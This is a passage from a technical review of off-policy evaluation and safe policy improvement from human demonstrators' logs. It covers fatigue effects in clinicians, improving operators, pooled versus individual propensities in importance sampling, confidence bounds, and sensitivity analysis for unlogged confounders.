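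But the result in the 2023 version comes from 1,017 tests and is only about two standard errors from zero. The score may also measure other things. The model gave higher scores to notes about Black and Hispanic patients, although their doctors had worked no more than other patients' doctors. Hsu and colleagues see this as a possible sign of unequal care. The score could also partly reflect the patient, and differences between patients might then explain some of the difference in test results.

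Many other studies use the time of day as a stand-in for fatigue. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined about 2 million appointments with 317 doctors in the Israeli military. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of appointments at 8:00 and 8.0% at 16:00, while emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. Neither antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections nor X-rays for back pain showed a consistent trend. Gutman and colleagues attribute the changes to fatigue, but soldiers who wake up ill may simply come in early.

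Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, show that changes in decisions over the day can be mistaken for fatigue. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care. The share of calls with the highest rating rose from 14.8% at around 8:00 to 21.1% at around midnight. Different people call at night, when other clinics are closed, so the rise could reflect a change in callers rather than tired nurses.

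To get around this, they compared nurses taking calls at the same time in the afternoon, when shifts overlapped. Morning-shift nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and afternoon-shift nurses for 0.6 hours, and callers reached them more or less at random. The researchers also compared calls before and after breaks. They fixed their analysis before they saw the data, and expected tired nurses to give higher ratings and to default more often to their usual rating for that type of call. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as under the hypothesis that it did.

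That ratio somewhat overstates the case because the analysis allowed in advance for effects far larger than a five-level scale could produce, which counts against finding any effect. The estimated effect size is more informative. Nurses near the end of a shift gave ratings 0.05 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range from zero to 0.10. Differences between nurses look much larger. The middle half of nurses gave the highest rating to between 11.5% and 19.5% of their calls, though some of that spread comes from working different hours. For a pooled baseline on this phone line, knowing which nurse took a call would probably matter more than knowing how long the nurse had been at work.

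Studies also disagree about what behavior to expect from a tired person. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making*, which followed 20 outpatient doctors, reports that they tended to order fewer tests in the last hour of the day than in the first. The doctors may have been avoiding extra decisions, but tired doctors could equally well order more tests to avoid thinking. As Andersson and colleagues complain, almost any pattern is easy to explain as fatigue afterwards.

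In *Thinking versus Doing*, Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence that a doctor's current workload affects what they order. They used two years of records from an emergency department in San Francisco. They measured load as the predicted complexity of the doctor's other patients over the previous 90 minutes, which depends largely on who happens to arrive. When load was one standard deviation higher, the same doctor ordered 7% more of the 25 most common tests and 5% fewer of the rest. Orders for medication, which take less thought, didn't change.

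The same doctor was also 28% more likely to admit a similar patient when load was in its highest tenth than in its lowest. This result is a little less secure because it uses the peak load during each visit. Patients who need admission may stay longer, and longer visits leave more time for a high peak. Still, the extra patients admitted were healthier than usual, which fits the idea that doctors are more cautious when busy.

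Load rises and falls within a shift, so hours worked would be a poor substitute for it. But an analyst can calculate load from ordinary hospital records and add it to the state, which they can't do for how well a doctor slept.

### Using only recent logs

An analyst can check for lasting change by splitting the logs in half by date and estimating the reference from each half. For the improving operator, the success rate would be about 50% in the first half and 70% in the second. This 20-point rise would be obvious with 1,000 trajectories, where the standard error of the difference is 3 points, but the analyst could easily miss it with 50, where the standard error is over 13 points. The two halves must also contain similar cases, since an operator who moves on to harder tasks can improve without succeeding more often.

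If the halves differ, the analyst can keep only recent trajectories. The table shows how this changes the estimate for the improving operator, whose current success rate is 80%.

| Trajectories kept | Expected estimate | Shortfall from 80% | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 points |
| Last 500 | 70% | 10 points | 2.0 points |
| Last 200 | 76% | 4 points | 3.0 points |
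| Last 100 | 78% | 2 points | 4.1 points |
| Last 50 | 79% | 1 point | 5.8 points |

The combined error is smallest with 100 to 150 trajectories. But when a demonstrator is learning, the shortfall always makes the reference too easy to beat, so an analyst who wants a safety guarantee might keep fewer trajectories or set the reference at the upper end of the confidence interval. With the last 200 trajectories, the 95% upper bound is about 81%.

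Estimating the whole policy takes far more data than estimating its success rate. Keeping only a tenth of the trajectories makes the additional margin from Simão and colleagues 3.2 times as large. As with an expert-only reference, the other logs can still help estimate what each action does if the operator's technique hasn't changed. However, SPIBB's proof doesn't cover this combination.

Fitting a trend uses all the data. A straight line fitted to the operator's 1,000 results would estimate current success at 80%, with a standard error of 2.8 points and no bias. It works well here because the example assumes that success rises in a straight line. Extended over another 500 results, the same line would predict 100% success, but most people level off before that. A straight line also fits sudden changes poorly. When a guideline raised the use of a drug from 10% to 50% halfway through the logs,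 the line would estimate current use at 60% rather than the actual 50%.

### Promising improvement in the future

A new policy will run in the future, so the most relevant comparison is with how the reference would perform then. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, aim for this kind of guarantee. Their method, SPIN, works as follows:

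1. Use importance sampling to estimate how a policy would have performed in each past episode.
2. Fit a smooth trend to these estimates and extend it to a future episode.
3. Calculate a confidence interval for the forecast by randomly flipping the signs of the trend's errors and refitting it many times.
4. Use part of the data to find the candidate with the highest lower bound.
5. On the rest of the data, compare the candidate's lower bound with the upper bound for the existing policy, and switch only if the candidate's is higher.

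SPIN was tested on a simulated recommender system whose user's interests changed with the seasons, and compared with a similar method that assumed nothing changed. Both methods were meant to keep the chance of returning a worse policy to at most 5%.

| Speed of change | Worse policies, ignoring change | Worse policies, SPIN | Average gain, ignoring change | Average gain, SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
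| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Ignoring change was most dangerous when the change was slow. Faster change made the past results noisier, so the estimates from the method that ignored it were less certain, and it kept the existing policy more often. With slow change, the results still looked reliable when they were already out of date. A demonstrator's gradual improvement can therefore matter even if it is hard to see from one week to the next.

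SPIN slightly missed the 5% target at the higher speeds, and its guarantee holds only approximately with limited data. It assumes that past actions don't cause the change in performance and that the change is smooth, which rules out an abrupt change such as a new guideline. It also requires the probabilities of the logged actions, and Chandak and colleagues warn that estimating them could lead to more failures.

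SPIN also assumes that the existing policy stays the same while the world changes, as when a diabetic patient's sensitivity to insulin shifts, whereas a learner changes while the world stays the same. An analyst could adapt the final test by comparing the candidate with a forecast made from the operator's own logged returns, which doesn't require importance sampling. For the improving operator, the policy worth 65% would then fail by a wide margin.

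Later methods relax some of SPIN's assumptions. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, allow for changes caused by the system's own actions as well as by outside factors. They assume that the rule governing these changes stays fixed. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) presents methods for estimating future performance and for learning a policy that will perform well in the future, and reports better results than existing methods on synthetic and real-world data.

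Changes caused by the system could matter a good deal for human baselines. If a robot takes over the task, the operator stops practising and may no longer reach the 80% that made the robot look like a poor replacement.

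## Whose action probabilities belong in an importance-sampling estimate?

SPIN, like many methods for testing a new policy, divides by the probability of the logged actions. When several people produced the logs, an analyst can use either the probabilities of the person who acted or those of the group. For a single decision, both give the right answer on average, and using the group's probabilities often gives a more precise estimate. For a sequence of decisions, an analyst who uses the group's probabilities needs the group's probability of the whole sequence. Multiplying the pooled policy's probabilities step by step gives a different number, and this error can make a bad policy look excellent.

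### Reweighting the logged runs

Write P_new(h) for the probability that the new policy produces a run h, P_log(h) for the probability that the demonstrators produce it, and G(h) for its return. The new policy's expected return is

Σ P_new(h) G(h) = Σ P_log(h) × [P_new(h) / P_log(h)] × G(h)

where the sums cover all possible runs. The right-hand side is an average over runs like those in the logs. An analyst can therefore estimate it by multiplying each logged return by the fraction in brackets, called the importance weight, and taking the mean.

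The chances of each next state cancel, which leaves the product of the new policy's action probabilities on top. There are three candidates for the bottom:

- Lᵢ(h), the product of the action probabilities of person i, who produced the run
- W(h) = Σ wᵢ Lᵢ(h), the demonstrator mixture's probability of the same actions, where wᵢ is person i's share of the runs
- the product of the pooled policy's probabilities, π̂(a | s), at each step

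Statisticians call the probability of a logged action its propensity. Lᵢ(h) uses individual propensities, and the last candidate uses pooled ones. Dividing by Lᵢ(h) or W(h) gives an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) as long as the logs could contain every run the new policy could produce. Dividing by the product of pooled propensities generally gives a biased estimate, unless a run has only one decision.

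### One decision

Suppose A chooses L with probability 0.9 and B chooses it with probability 0.1. Each supplies half the data, all from the same state. The new policy always chooses L, which always earns 1 point.

With individual propensities, A's L decisions get a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11 and B's get a weight of 10. R decisions get a weight of zero because the new policy never chooses R. Each person's weighted rewards average 1. With pooled propensities, L has a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 2, so A's weighted rewards average 1.8 and B's average 0.2, but the overall mean is still 1.

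Pooled propensities give a more precise estimate. The variance per case is 0.36 with pooled propensities and 4.56 with individual ones. Nearly all of the larger variance comes from B's rare choices of L. With 1,000 cases, the standard errors are 0.02 and 0.07.

These figures are for datasets with exactly equal numbers of cases from A and B. If a coin toss decided who handled each case, the pooled variance would be 1.00, because the share of A's cases would vary between datasets. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, show that fixing the numbers never increases the variance of the pooled estimate. They call the sources of the data "loggers", which can be people or software.

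Individual propensities give a better estimate if the analyst gives less weight to the person whose data are noisier. Agarwal and colleagues (2017) proposed weighting each logger's estimate by its precision, which is the number of cases divided by the variance per case. In the example, B's estimate then gets a weight of about 1%, and the variance falls to 0.22, below the pooled 0.36. But pooling sometimes has the lower variance. If the new policy tosses a coin between L and R, and both earn 1, it matches the pooled policy exactly, so every pooled weight is 1 and the estimate has no variance. Precision weighting leaves a variance of 1.78. Agarwal and colleagues showed that pooling and precision weighting are both at least as good as a plain average with individual propensities, but they could not show which of the two to prefer.

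Kallus and colleagues resolved this by looking for the best possible estimator. It uses pooled propensities together with a reward model, q(s, a), which predicts the average reward for each action in each state. Each case gets the score

(predicted reward under the new policy) + (pooled weight) × (actual reward − predicted reward)

If the prediction is right, the second term adds only the noise in the reward itself. This estimator is doubly robust, meaning that with enough data it is correct if either the reward model or the propensities are correct. The table compares variances per case, including a version of the example in which L earns 1 point in only 80% of cases.

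| Method | L always earns 1 | L earns 1 in 80% of cases | Coin-tossing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual propensities, plain average | 4.56 | 3.80 | 1.78 |
| Individual propensities, precision-weighted | 0.22 | 0.48 | 1.78 |
| Pooled propensities | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Pooled propensities with an exact reward model | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

The last row is the efficiency bound, the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve as the data grow. Kallus and colleagues prove that knowing who made each decision doesn't lower this bound. In the example, once we know that someone chose L and what it earned, knowing who chose it adds no information about what L is worth.

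Knowing who logged each case can still help when the reward model is imperfect. Kallus and colleagues tested their methods on images of handwritten digits, where an action is a guess at the digit. One logger mostly followed a trained classifier and the other mostly guessed at random. Fitting the reward model to minimise the estimate's variance, with the number of cases per logger held fixed, reduced the error by up to 45% compared with a fit that ignored who logged each case.

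Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, avoid the reward model altogether. They start with the pooled estimate and add a correction built from the loggers' own probabilities:

score = R × π_new(a | s) / π̂(a | s) + Σ αₖ − Σ αₖ πₖ(a | s) / π̂(a | s)

Here R is the reward, πₖ is logger k's policy, and the sums cover the loggers. The correction averages zero for any αₖ, so it adds no bias, and the data determine which values reduce the variance most. In the first version of the example, the best values are 1.125 for A and −0.125 for B. Action L then scores 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 and action R scores 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so every case gives the right answer.

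The method works perfectly here because two people's policies can represent any pattern of rewards over two actions. With many states and few people, the policies can't represent every pattern, and the estimator falls short of the efficiency bound. It also needs each person's probabilities separately, so an analyst who doesn't know them has to know who made each decision. Still, it generally beat the earlier estimators without a reward model on four classification datasets. Huh and Seo leave sequences of decisions for future work.

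### Several decisions

Now suppose that each run has two decisions, each L earns half a point, and the state doesn't record earlier actions. The new policy still earns 1 in total. A chooses L twice in 81% of A's runs and B does so in 1% of B's, so LL makes up 41% of the logs. But the pooled probability of L is 0.5 at each decision, which gives LL a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 gives each LL run a weight of 4, so the estimate averages 0.41 × 4 = 1.64.

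With five decisions worth 0.2 points each, 29.5% of the runs choose L every time. The product of the pooled probabilities for such a run is 1/32, so the estimate averages 9.45, even though no run can earn more than 1. More data doesn't help, because the pooled probability of 0.5 is exactly right for each decision taken separately.

The estimate can also be too low. Suppose the state records whether a decision is the first or the second, and the new policy chooses L and then R. Only 9% of logged runs do this, but the product of the pooled propensities is 0.25. If LR earns 1 point, the estimate averages 0.36 instead of the true value of 1. Multiplying pooled propensities therefore overrates policies that act like one consistent demonstrator and underrates policies that combine different people's habits.

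The next table compares the two correct methods, again with equal numbers of runs from A and B.

| Decisions | Largest weight, individual propensities | Variance per run | Weight from the mixture, 1 / W(h) | Variance per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.56 | 2.00 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 2.44 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 3.39 | 1.39 |

With five decisions, the estimate from individual propensities is unbiased but almost useless. In a dataset of 1,000 runs, A's half contributes about 0.5 to the estimate, and B's half contributes nothing unless B chooses L all five times in a run. That happens in about one dataset in 200, and the estimate then jumps to over 100. An analyst who sees one typical dataset will conclude that the new policy earns 0.5.

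Precision weighting would solve this if the analyst knew the true variances, because B would get almost no weight. But when B's 500 scores are all zero, their estimated variance is also zero. A program that doesn't check for this would treat B's estimate as perfectly precise, give it all the weight, and estimate the new policy's return as zero.

The mixture avoids both problems because W(h) is at least wᵢ Lᵢ(h) for every person i. If A produced half of the runs, no run can get more than twice the weight it would get using A's action probabilities alone. So one person who often behaves like the new policy is enough to keep the weights moderate, however unusual the others are.

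Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proves that correct importance weights have an expected value of exactly 1, so an analyst can check the weights by averaging them. Averages of 1.64 and 9.45 would reveal the mistakes above, but this check can miss errors. If the new policy is the pooled policy itself, every weight based on pooled propensities is 1, and the estimate is the demonstrators' average return. That estimate is wrong if the state leaves out something that matters. Suppose a two-decision run earns 1 point only if both choices are the same. The demonstrators average 0.82 points, so the estimate is 0.82, but the pooled policy averages only 0.5. Correct weights can also fail the check. With individual propensities and five decisions, they average only 0.5 in the typical dataset above.

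### Other ways to weight a run

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This usually reduces the variance and keeps the estimate within the range of the logged returns. It also removes the error from pooled propensities for the policy that always chooses L, because every matching run has the same weight and the error in that weight cancels. In general, it only reduces the error. For example, if the new policy chooses L with probability 0.7 at each of the two decisions, its true return is 0.7. Pooled propensities give an estimate of 0.88 with ordinary importance sampling and 0.80 with weighted importance sampling.

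Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward by the probability ratios of only the actions taken up to that point. With five decisions, this reduces the pooled estimate from 9.45 to 4.05, because earlier rewards are multiplied by fewer ratios.

Marginalised importance sampling divides the new policy's expected visits to each state-action pair by the demonstrators' visits, instead of multiplying propensities over a run. In the example, the demonstrators choose L half the time at every step and the new policy always chooses it, so each logged L gets a weight of 2. The estimate averages 1 for runs of any length. Pooling is harmless here because it preserves the visits, as long as the state is sufficient and the logs contain a reward for each step. The example has only one state, but in realistic problems the analyst also has to estimate how often the new policy would visit each state.

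### Letting earlier actions into the propensity

An analyst who doesn't know who produced each run can still recover W(h) by letting the propensity depend on earlier actions. Half of the two-decision runs begin with L. After an L, the next action is L with probability 0.82, as with the two inconsistent drivers. The product, 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, is the correct probability of LL.

For longer runs, remembering one action removes most of the error but not all of it. The table shows the results for five decisions.

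| Earlier actions remembered | Estimated probability of five L's | Weight | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 32.0 | 9.45 |
| The last one | 0.226 | 4.42 | 1.31 |
| The last two | 0.289 | 3.46 | 1.02 |
| All | 0.295 | 3.39 | 1.00 |

The analyst can also count matching runs directly instead of multiplying probabilities. Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018) do something similar in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. When they fit a model of the environment, they give extra weight to runs whose actions have matched the new policy so far. The extra weight is inversely proportional to the share of runs that match, which is 0.41 in the two-decision example. They warn that few runs still match after many steps, which is a serious problem for a hospital stay with 120 hourly decisions.

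### How a confidence bound can approve a worse policy

An average can be far from the truth by chance, so an analyst deciding whether to deploy a policy would rather have a lower bound on its expected return. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) derive one in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

1. Label each run with the policy that produced it, and multiply its return by its importance weight to get a score.
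2. Use a twentieth of the runs to choose a cap, c.
3. In the remaining n runs, reduce every score above c to c.
4. Calculate the mean m and the variance v of the capped scores.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is at least

m − √[2v ln(2/δ) / n] − 7c ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)]

Capping is safe because it can only lower the average score, and it can make the lower bound much tighter. In a simulated task where a car has to climb a hill, the largest possible score was about 2.5 billion, but the largest of 100,000 observed scores was 316 and the average was 0.191. With capping, Thomas and colleagues obtained a 95% lower bound of 0.154, while a standard bound based on the largest possible score was about −5.8 million.

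The proof requires independent runs, scores that are never negative, and an expected score for each run no higher than the new policy's true return. True individual propensities satisfy the last condition, and so do the mixture's probabilities if each run's demonstrator is drawn at random. If A and B each have a fixed number of runs, the mixture's probabilities put A's expected score above the true return and B's below it, so A's runs violate the condition. But with a single cap for all runs, the condition only has to hold for the average over all runs, so the bound still applies.

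Multiplying pooled propensities can badly violate the condition. Suppose each L in a five-decision run earns 0.02 points and each R earns 0.16. Together, the demonstrators choose each action half the time, so they average 0.45 points per run. A new policy that always chooses L earns 0.1. With pooled propensities, each logged run of five L's scores 32 × 0.1 = 3.2, and the average score across all runs is 0.94. With 1,000 runs, a cap of 3.2 and 95% confidence, the lower bound is about 0.79.

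The analyst would approve a policy that loses more than three quarters of the demonstrators' average return. More data would only make the analyst more confident, since the lower bound would rise towards 0.94. With the mixture's probabilities, the lower bound is about 0.08, and the analyst would reject the policy.

Individual propensities keep the bound valid but can make it too cautious. In the earlier version where L earns 0.2 points at each step and the new policy earns 1, individual propensities with 1,000 runs and a cap of 1.7 give a lower bound of about 0.42, because B's half of the data contributes almost nothing. The mixture gives about 0.84. The theorem also allows a different cap for each run, and runs with a higher cap count for less. Giving B's runs a very high cap therefore raises the individual-propensity bound to about 0.84 as well.

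### Actions that some people never take

Using individual propensities can bias the estimate when a demonstrator never takes an action that the new policy takes. Suppose demonstrator A always starts a drug in some state, demonstrator B never does, and they handle equal numbers of cases. A new policy that always starts the drug earns 1. With individual propensities, A's cases get a weight of 1 and B's get zero, so the plain average is 0.5. With pooled propensities, A's cases get a weight of 2, and the average is 1, as it should be. Kallus and colleagues point out that the pooled estimate requires only that someone in the group sometimes takes each action the new policy might take. Methods that combine separate estimates for each person require every person to sometimes take each of those actions.

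For runs of more than one step, checking that the pooled policy covers the new policy's actions in each state isn't enough. Suppose demonstrator A always chooses L, demonstrator B always chooses R, and the new policy chooses L and then R. The pooled policy gives both actions positive probability at both steps, but no logged run contains L followed by R, so every run has an importance weight of zero. Any method that relies on complete matching runs will fail here, whichever propensities it uses. Marginalised importance sampling can still work, because it combines evidence from different people's runs.

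Actions missing from the data damage a lower bound less than multiplying pooled propensities does. Thomas and colleagues show that when returns are never negative, missing actions can only reduce the expected score, so the bound remains valid. Underestimating the reference policy's value in the same way is dangerous, because a worse policy could then appear to be an improvement.

Weighted importance sampling doesn't have this protection. In an example from Thomas's dissertation, the new policy takes two actions equally often, one worth 0 and the other worth 1, and the logs contain only the action worth 1. The policy's true value is 0.5, but the weighted estimate is 1.

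Even when the old policy supports a run, the run may be too unlikely to appear in the data. In another of Thomas's experiments, on a small grid, one run had a probability of about 0.5 under the new policy and about 10⁻⁴⁷ under the old one. The ordinary estimate is guaranteed to be right on average, but that average depends on a run that nobody will ever see. Even after 4 million runs, none of the estimators came close to the new policy's true value.

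### Estimating the probabilities

With human demonstrators, an analyst has to estimate the propensities, which can improve the result. Suppose A's true probability of choosing L is 0.9, but A happened to choose it in 46 of 50 logged cases. For the policy that always chooses L, the estimate from A's data is 0.92 / 0.9 = 1.02 with the true propensity and 1 with the observed frequency of 0.92. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the propensities from the same data often reduced the error in simulated sequential tasks too.

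Hanna and colleagues guarantee that the estimate approaches the truth if the fitted type of policy includes the one that produced the logs. A policy that depends only on the current state can't represent a mixture of different people, so the guarantee doesn't cover pooled action probabilities. They also note that multiplying estimated state-based probabilities may not reproduce how often a run occurs in the logs. In their setting, where each logged policy depends only on the state, this mismatch comes from chance and shrinks as the data grow. With A and B, more data won't close the gap between 0.25 and 0.41.

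History can help even when the true policy doesn't use it. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, explain why. Fitting extra details to the data corrects for more of the luck in which actions happened to occur, much as the observed 0.92 did. For ordinary importance sampling, they split the mean squared error into a variance that never increases with a longer memory and a remainder that covers bias. Their limit on the remainder is proportional to

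(k + 1) × C^(2T) / n^(3/2)

where k is the number of earlier steps remembered, n is the number of runs, T is their length, and C is the largest ratio between the new policy's probability and the fitted one for any action. The variance part shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it dominates with enough data. But if C is 2, ten extra steps multiply the limit on the remainder by about a million.

The effect of a longer memory depends on the estimator:

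| Estimator | Variance with large samples | Bias with small samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or per-decision importance sampling | Falls | Rises |
| Doubly robust, wrong value model | Falls | Rises |
| Doubly robust, correct value model | Unchanged | Rises |
| Marginalised importance sampling | Rises | Rises |

Zhou and colleagues assume that the true behaviour policy depends only on the current state, so including history is optional in their analysis. For a varied group of demonstrators, including history also removes a bias that would otherwise never go away. The analyst therefore has more reason to include it, even though this means estimating more probabilities.

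Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing the memory length by balancing the estimated variance against a penalty for longer histories. Their printed formula subtracts the penalty, which would favour longer histories, so the sign is probably an error. The rule doesn't measure bias directly, but in the example with five decisions the variance falls along with the bias, so a corrected version would probably still choose some memory.

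Even with the right history, small errors in the probabilities can build up. If the true probability is 0.50 at every step and a model estimates 0.44, the weight of a 15-step run is 6.8 times its correct value. In a simulated 15-step navigation task, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that average errors as small as 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could produce errors of more than 50% in the estimated value of a policy (*Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*).

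Raghu and colleagues then compared models on the records of patients with sepsis, where doctors chose among 25 combinations of drug doses. A model is well calibrated if actions it gives a 30% probability occur about 30% of the time. They measured the largest difference between the estimated and actual probabilities for any group of actions. For the sickest patients, this difference averaged 0.43 for a neural network, which was often overconfident, and 0.20 for a simple method that looks up what doctors did for similar patients.

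The comparison somewhat favours the simple method, because the "actual" probabilities also came from looking up similar patients, in a separate part of the data. But the simple method also estimated policy values better, with a mean squared error of 2.5 compared with 4.0 for the network when the researchers split the patients at random. With a doubly robust estimator, the two methods performed almost identically, because the predicted values mattered much more than the weights.

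Pooled propensities can be well calibrated for single decisions and still give the wrong probability for a sequence when multiplied. In the example with A and B, the pooled model is perfectly calibrated, since it gives L a probability of 50% and L occurs in 50% of decisions. But multiplying its probabilities gives a 25% chance of two L's in a row, while in the logs they would occur 41% of the time. An analyst therefore also needs to check sequences, for example by making this comparison.

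For a single decision, moderate errors have little effect on the doubly robust estimator from Kallus and colleagues because its bias depends on the product of the errors in the propensities and the reward model. Suppose an analyst estimates the pooled probability of L as 0.55 instead of 0.50, and the reward for L as 0.9 instead of 1. The doubly robust estimate averages 0.99, while importance sampling alone averages 0.91. Huh and Seo's estimator generally lacks this protection, so errors in the propensities affect it directly.

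All of these estimates assume that the logged state and history contain everything that influenced both the action and the outcome.

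## What if demonstrators acted on information that was never logged?

If demonstrators acted on information that the logs omit, and that information also affected the outcome, a helpful treatment can look harmful in the logs. Collecting more logs of the same kind doesn't correct this error, which is due to an unlogged confounder. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, note that clinicians rely on what they see and on conversations with patients, which electronic records usually don't capture.

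### A helpful treatment that looks harmful

Suppose half of a ward's patients are severely ill, and the log doesn't record which half.

| Patients | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 70% | 40% |
| Mild | 85% | 95% |
| All | 77.5% | 67.5% |

An expert treats only the severe patients, and 82.5% of the expert's patients survive. A novice can't tell the two kinds apart and treats half of all patients at random, so 72.5% survive. If both see equal numbers of similar patients, the logs look like this:

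| Logs | Survival among treated | Survival among untreated | Survival overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 70% | 95% | 82.5% |
| Novice | 77.5% | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| Pooled | 73.75% | 81.25% | 77.5% |

In the pooled logs, treatment seems to lower survival by 7.5 points because three quarters of the treated patients were severely ill, compared with a quarter of the untreated ones. An algorithm would estimate that never treating anyone gives 81.25% survival, which is higher than the 77.5% that the two clinicians achieved together. Survival would actually fall to 67.5% if no one were treated.

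SPIBB's count threshold doesn't prevent this error. Both actions are common enough in the logs to pass it, so SPIBB uses both estimates and moves all the probability to not treating. Treatment has about an 82% chance of looking worse in the logs with 100 patients, and over 99% with 1,000. The guarantees discussed so far allow for random error, which shrinks as data accumulate, but more data won't reduce this error.

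Returning the pooled policy unchanged isn't safe either. Both clinicians treat half of their patients, so the pooled policy treats each patient with probability one half and achieves 72.5%, which is 5 points below the clinicians' average. The theorem that the pooled policy matches the demonstrators' average requires a state that includes everything relevant, and this one omits severity. No policy that ignores severity can do better than treating everyone, which only equals the clinicians' 77.5%.

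### What the demonstrators' names reveal

If the log records which demonstrator treated each patient, an analyst can see that the expert and the novice have the same recorded policy but survival rates that differ by 10 points. Treatment also seems to lower survival by 25 points in the expert's logs and raise it by 10 in the novice's. If the two clinicians see similar patients and give the treatment equally well, some missing information must explain these differences.

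An analyst can't tell from the clinicians' names whose logs to trust. One who trusts the better clinician will conclude that treatment is very harmful. Estimating the effect separately for each clinician and averaging the results gives a loss of 7.5 points, the same as pooling.

The novice's logs alone rank the two options correctly, because choosing at random spreads the severe patients evenly between the treated and untreated groups, as a randomised trial would. But the analyst has to know that the novice chose at random to rely on that ranking. If a different novice misread the signs and treated 20% of severe patients and 80% of mild ones, treatment would appear to add 31 points instead of 10. Agreement between demonstrators doesn't prove that their logs rank the options correctly either, since two experts who both treat only severe patients will have matching logs that are equally misleading.

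### Putting a limit on the hidden influence

An analyst who can't recover the missing information can use sensitivity analysis, which assumes a limit on how strongly that information affected decisions. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) use this method to look for a policy that beats a baseline under every possibility within the limit.

Let ẽ be the probability of the logged action given the logged state, and let e be its probability given the missing information as well. The limit, Γ, applies to the ratio of their odds:

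1/Γ ≤ [e / (1 − e)] / [ẽ / (1 − ẽ)] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, the missing information had no influence. In the pooled logs, ẽ is 0.5, so the odds of treatment are 1. Severe patients had a 75% chance of treatment, or odds of 3, and mild patients had a 25% chance, or odds of 1/3. A Γ of 3 is therefore enough to cover the hidden influence. (Under Kallus and Zhou's definition of e, which uses the patient's potential outcome instead of its hidden cause, a Γ of about 2.5 would be enough.) No finite Γ would be enough for the expert alone, because severity determines every decision the expert makes. Pooling helps in this respect because the novice's random choices dilute the influence of severity.

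The method has three steps:

1. Calculate the range of importance weights that each logged case could have, from 1 + (1/ẽ − 1)/Γ to 1 + Γ(1/ẽ − 1). With ẽ at 0.5 and Γ at 3, the range is 1.33 to 4.
2. For each candidate policy, find the weights within those ranges that make its improvement over the baseline as small as possible.
3. Choose the candidate whose smallest improvement is largest.

The table applies this to never treating, with the pooled policy as the baseline. The true change is a loss of 5 points.

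| Γ | Smallest possible gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 1.1 | 2.1 points | 5.4 points |
| 1.5 | −3.3 points | 10.7 points |
| 3 | −15.2 points | 22.2 points |

With Γ at 3, the method rejects both never treating and treating everyone, so it returns the baseline. It rejects treating everyone because that might lose 22 points, although it would actually gain 5. The apparent benefit of never treating could vanish at a Γ of only about 1.24, which corresponds to hidden information that raises some patients' chance of treatment from 50% to 55%. Data from more patients wouldn't narrow these ranges.

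Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the data grow. The proof requires Γ to be large enough, and no one can tell from the logs whether it is. An analyst who set Γ at 1.1 would stop treating everyone and lose 5 points.

To choose a plausible value, they suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. The analyst then has to judge whether the missing information could matter as much as a recorded variable such as age. This method would fail on a ward where clinicians rely more on a patient's unrecorded severity than on anything they write down.

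The baseline also affects which policy the method selects. Kallus and Zhou usually use treating nobody as the baseline. In the example with Γ at 3, the method would return that baseline, with its 67.5% survival, and its guarantee would still hold. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also defines the worst-case gain relative to any given baseline. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) offers a more precise estimator for this kind of comparison. In that paper's simulations, its method was the only one tested that remained robust as the hidden influence grew.

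A more basic limitation is that the baseline can depend only on logged information. The clinicians' actual decisions therefore can't serve as the baseline, as Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024) point out in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*. The guarantee is that a new policy will do at least as well as the coin-tossing pooled policy, which has a 72.5% survival rate, but not necessarily as well as the clinicians, who have a 77.5% rate. An analyst could compare a candidate's lower bound directly with the survival rate in the logs, which needs no correction. But with Γ at 3, the lower bound for treating everyone is only 48%.

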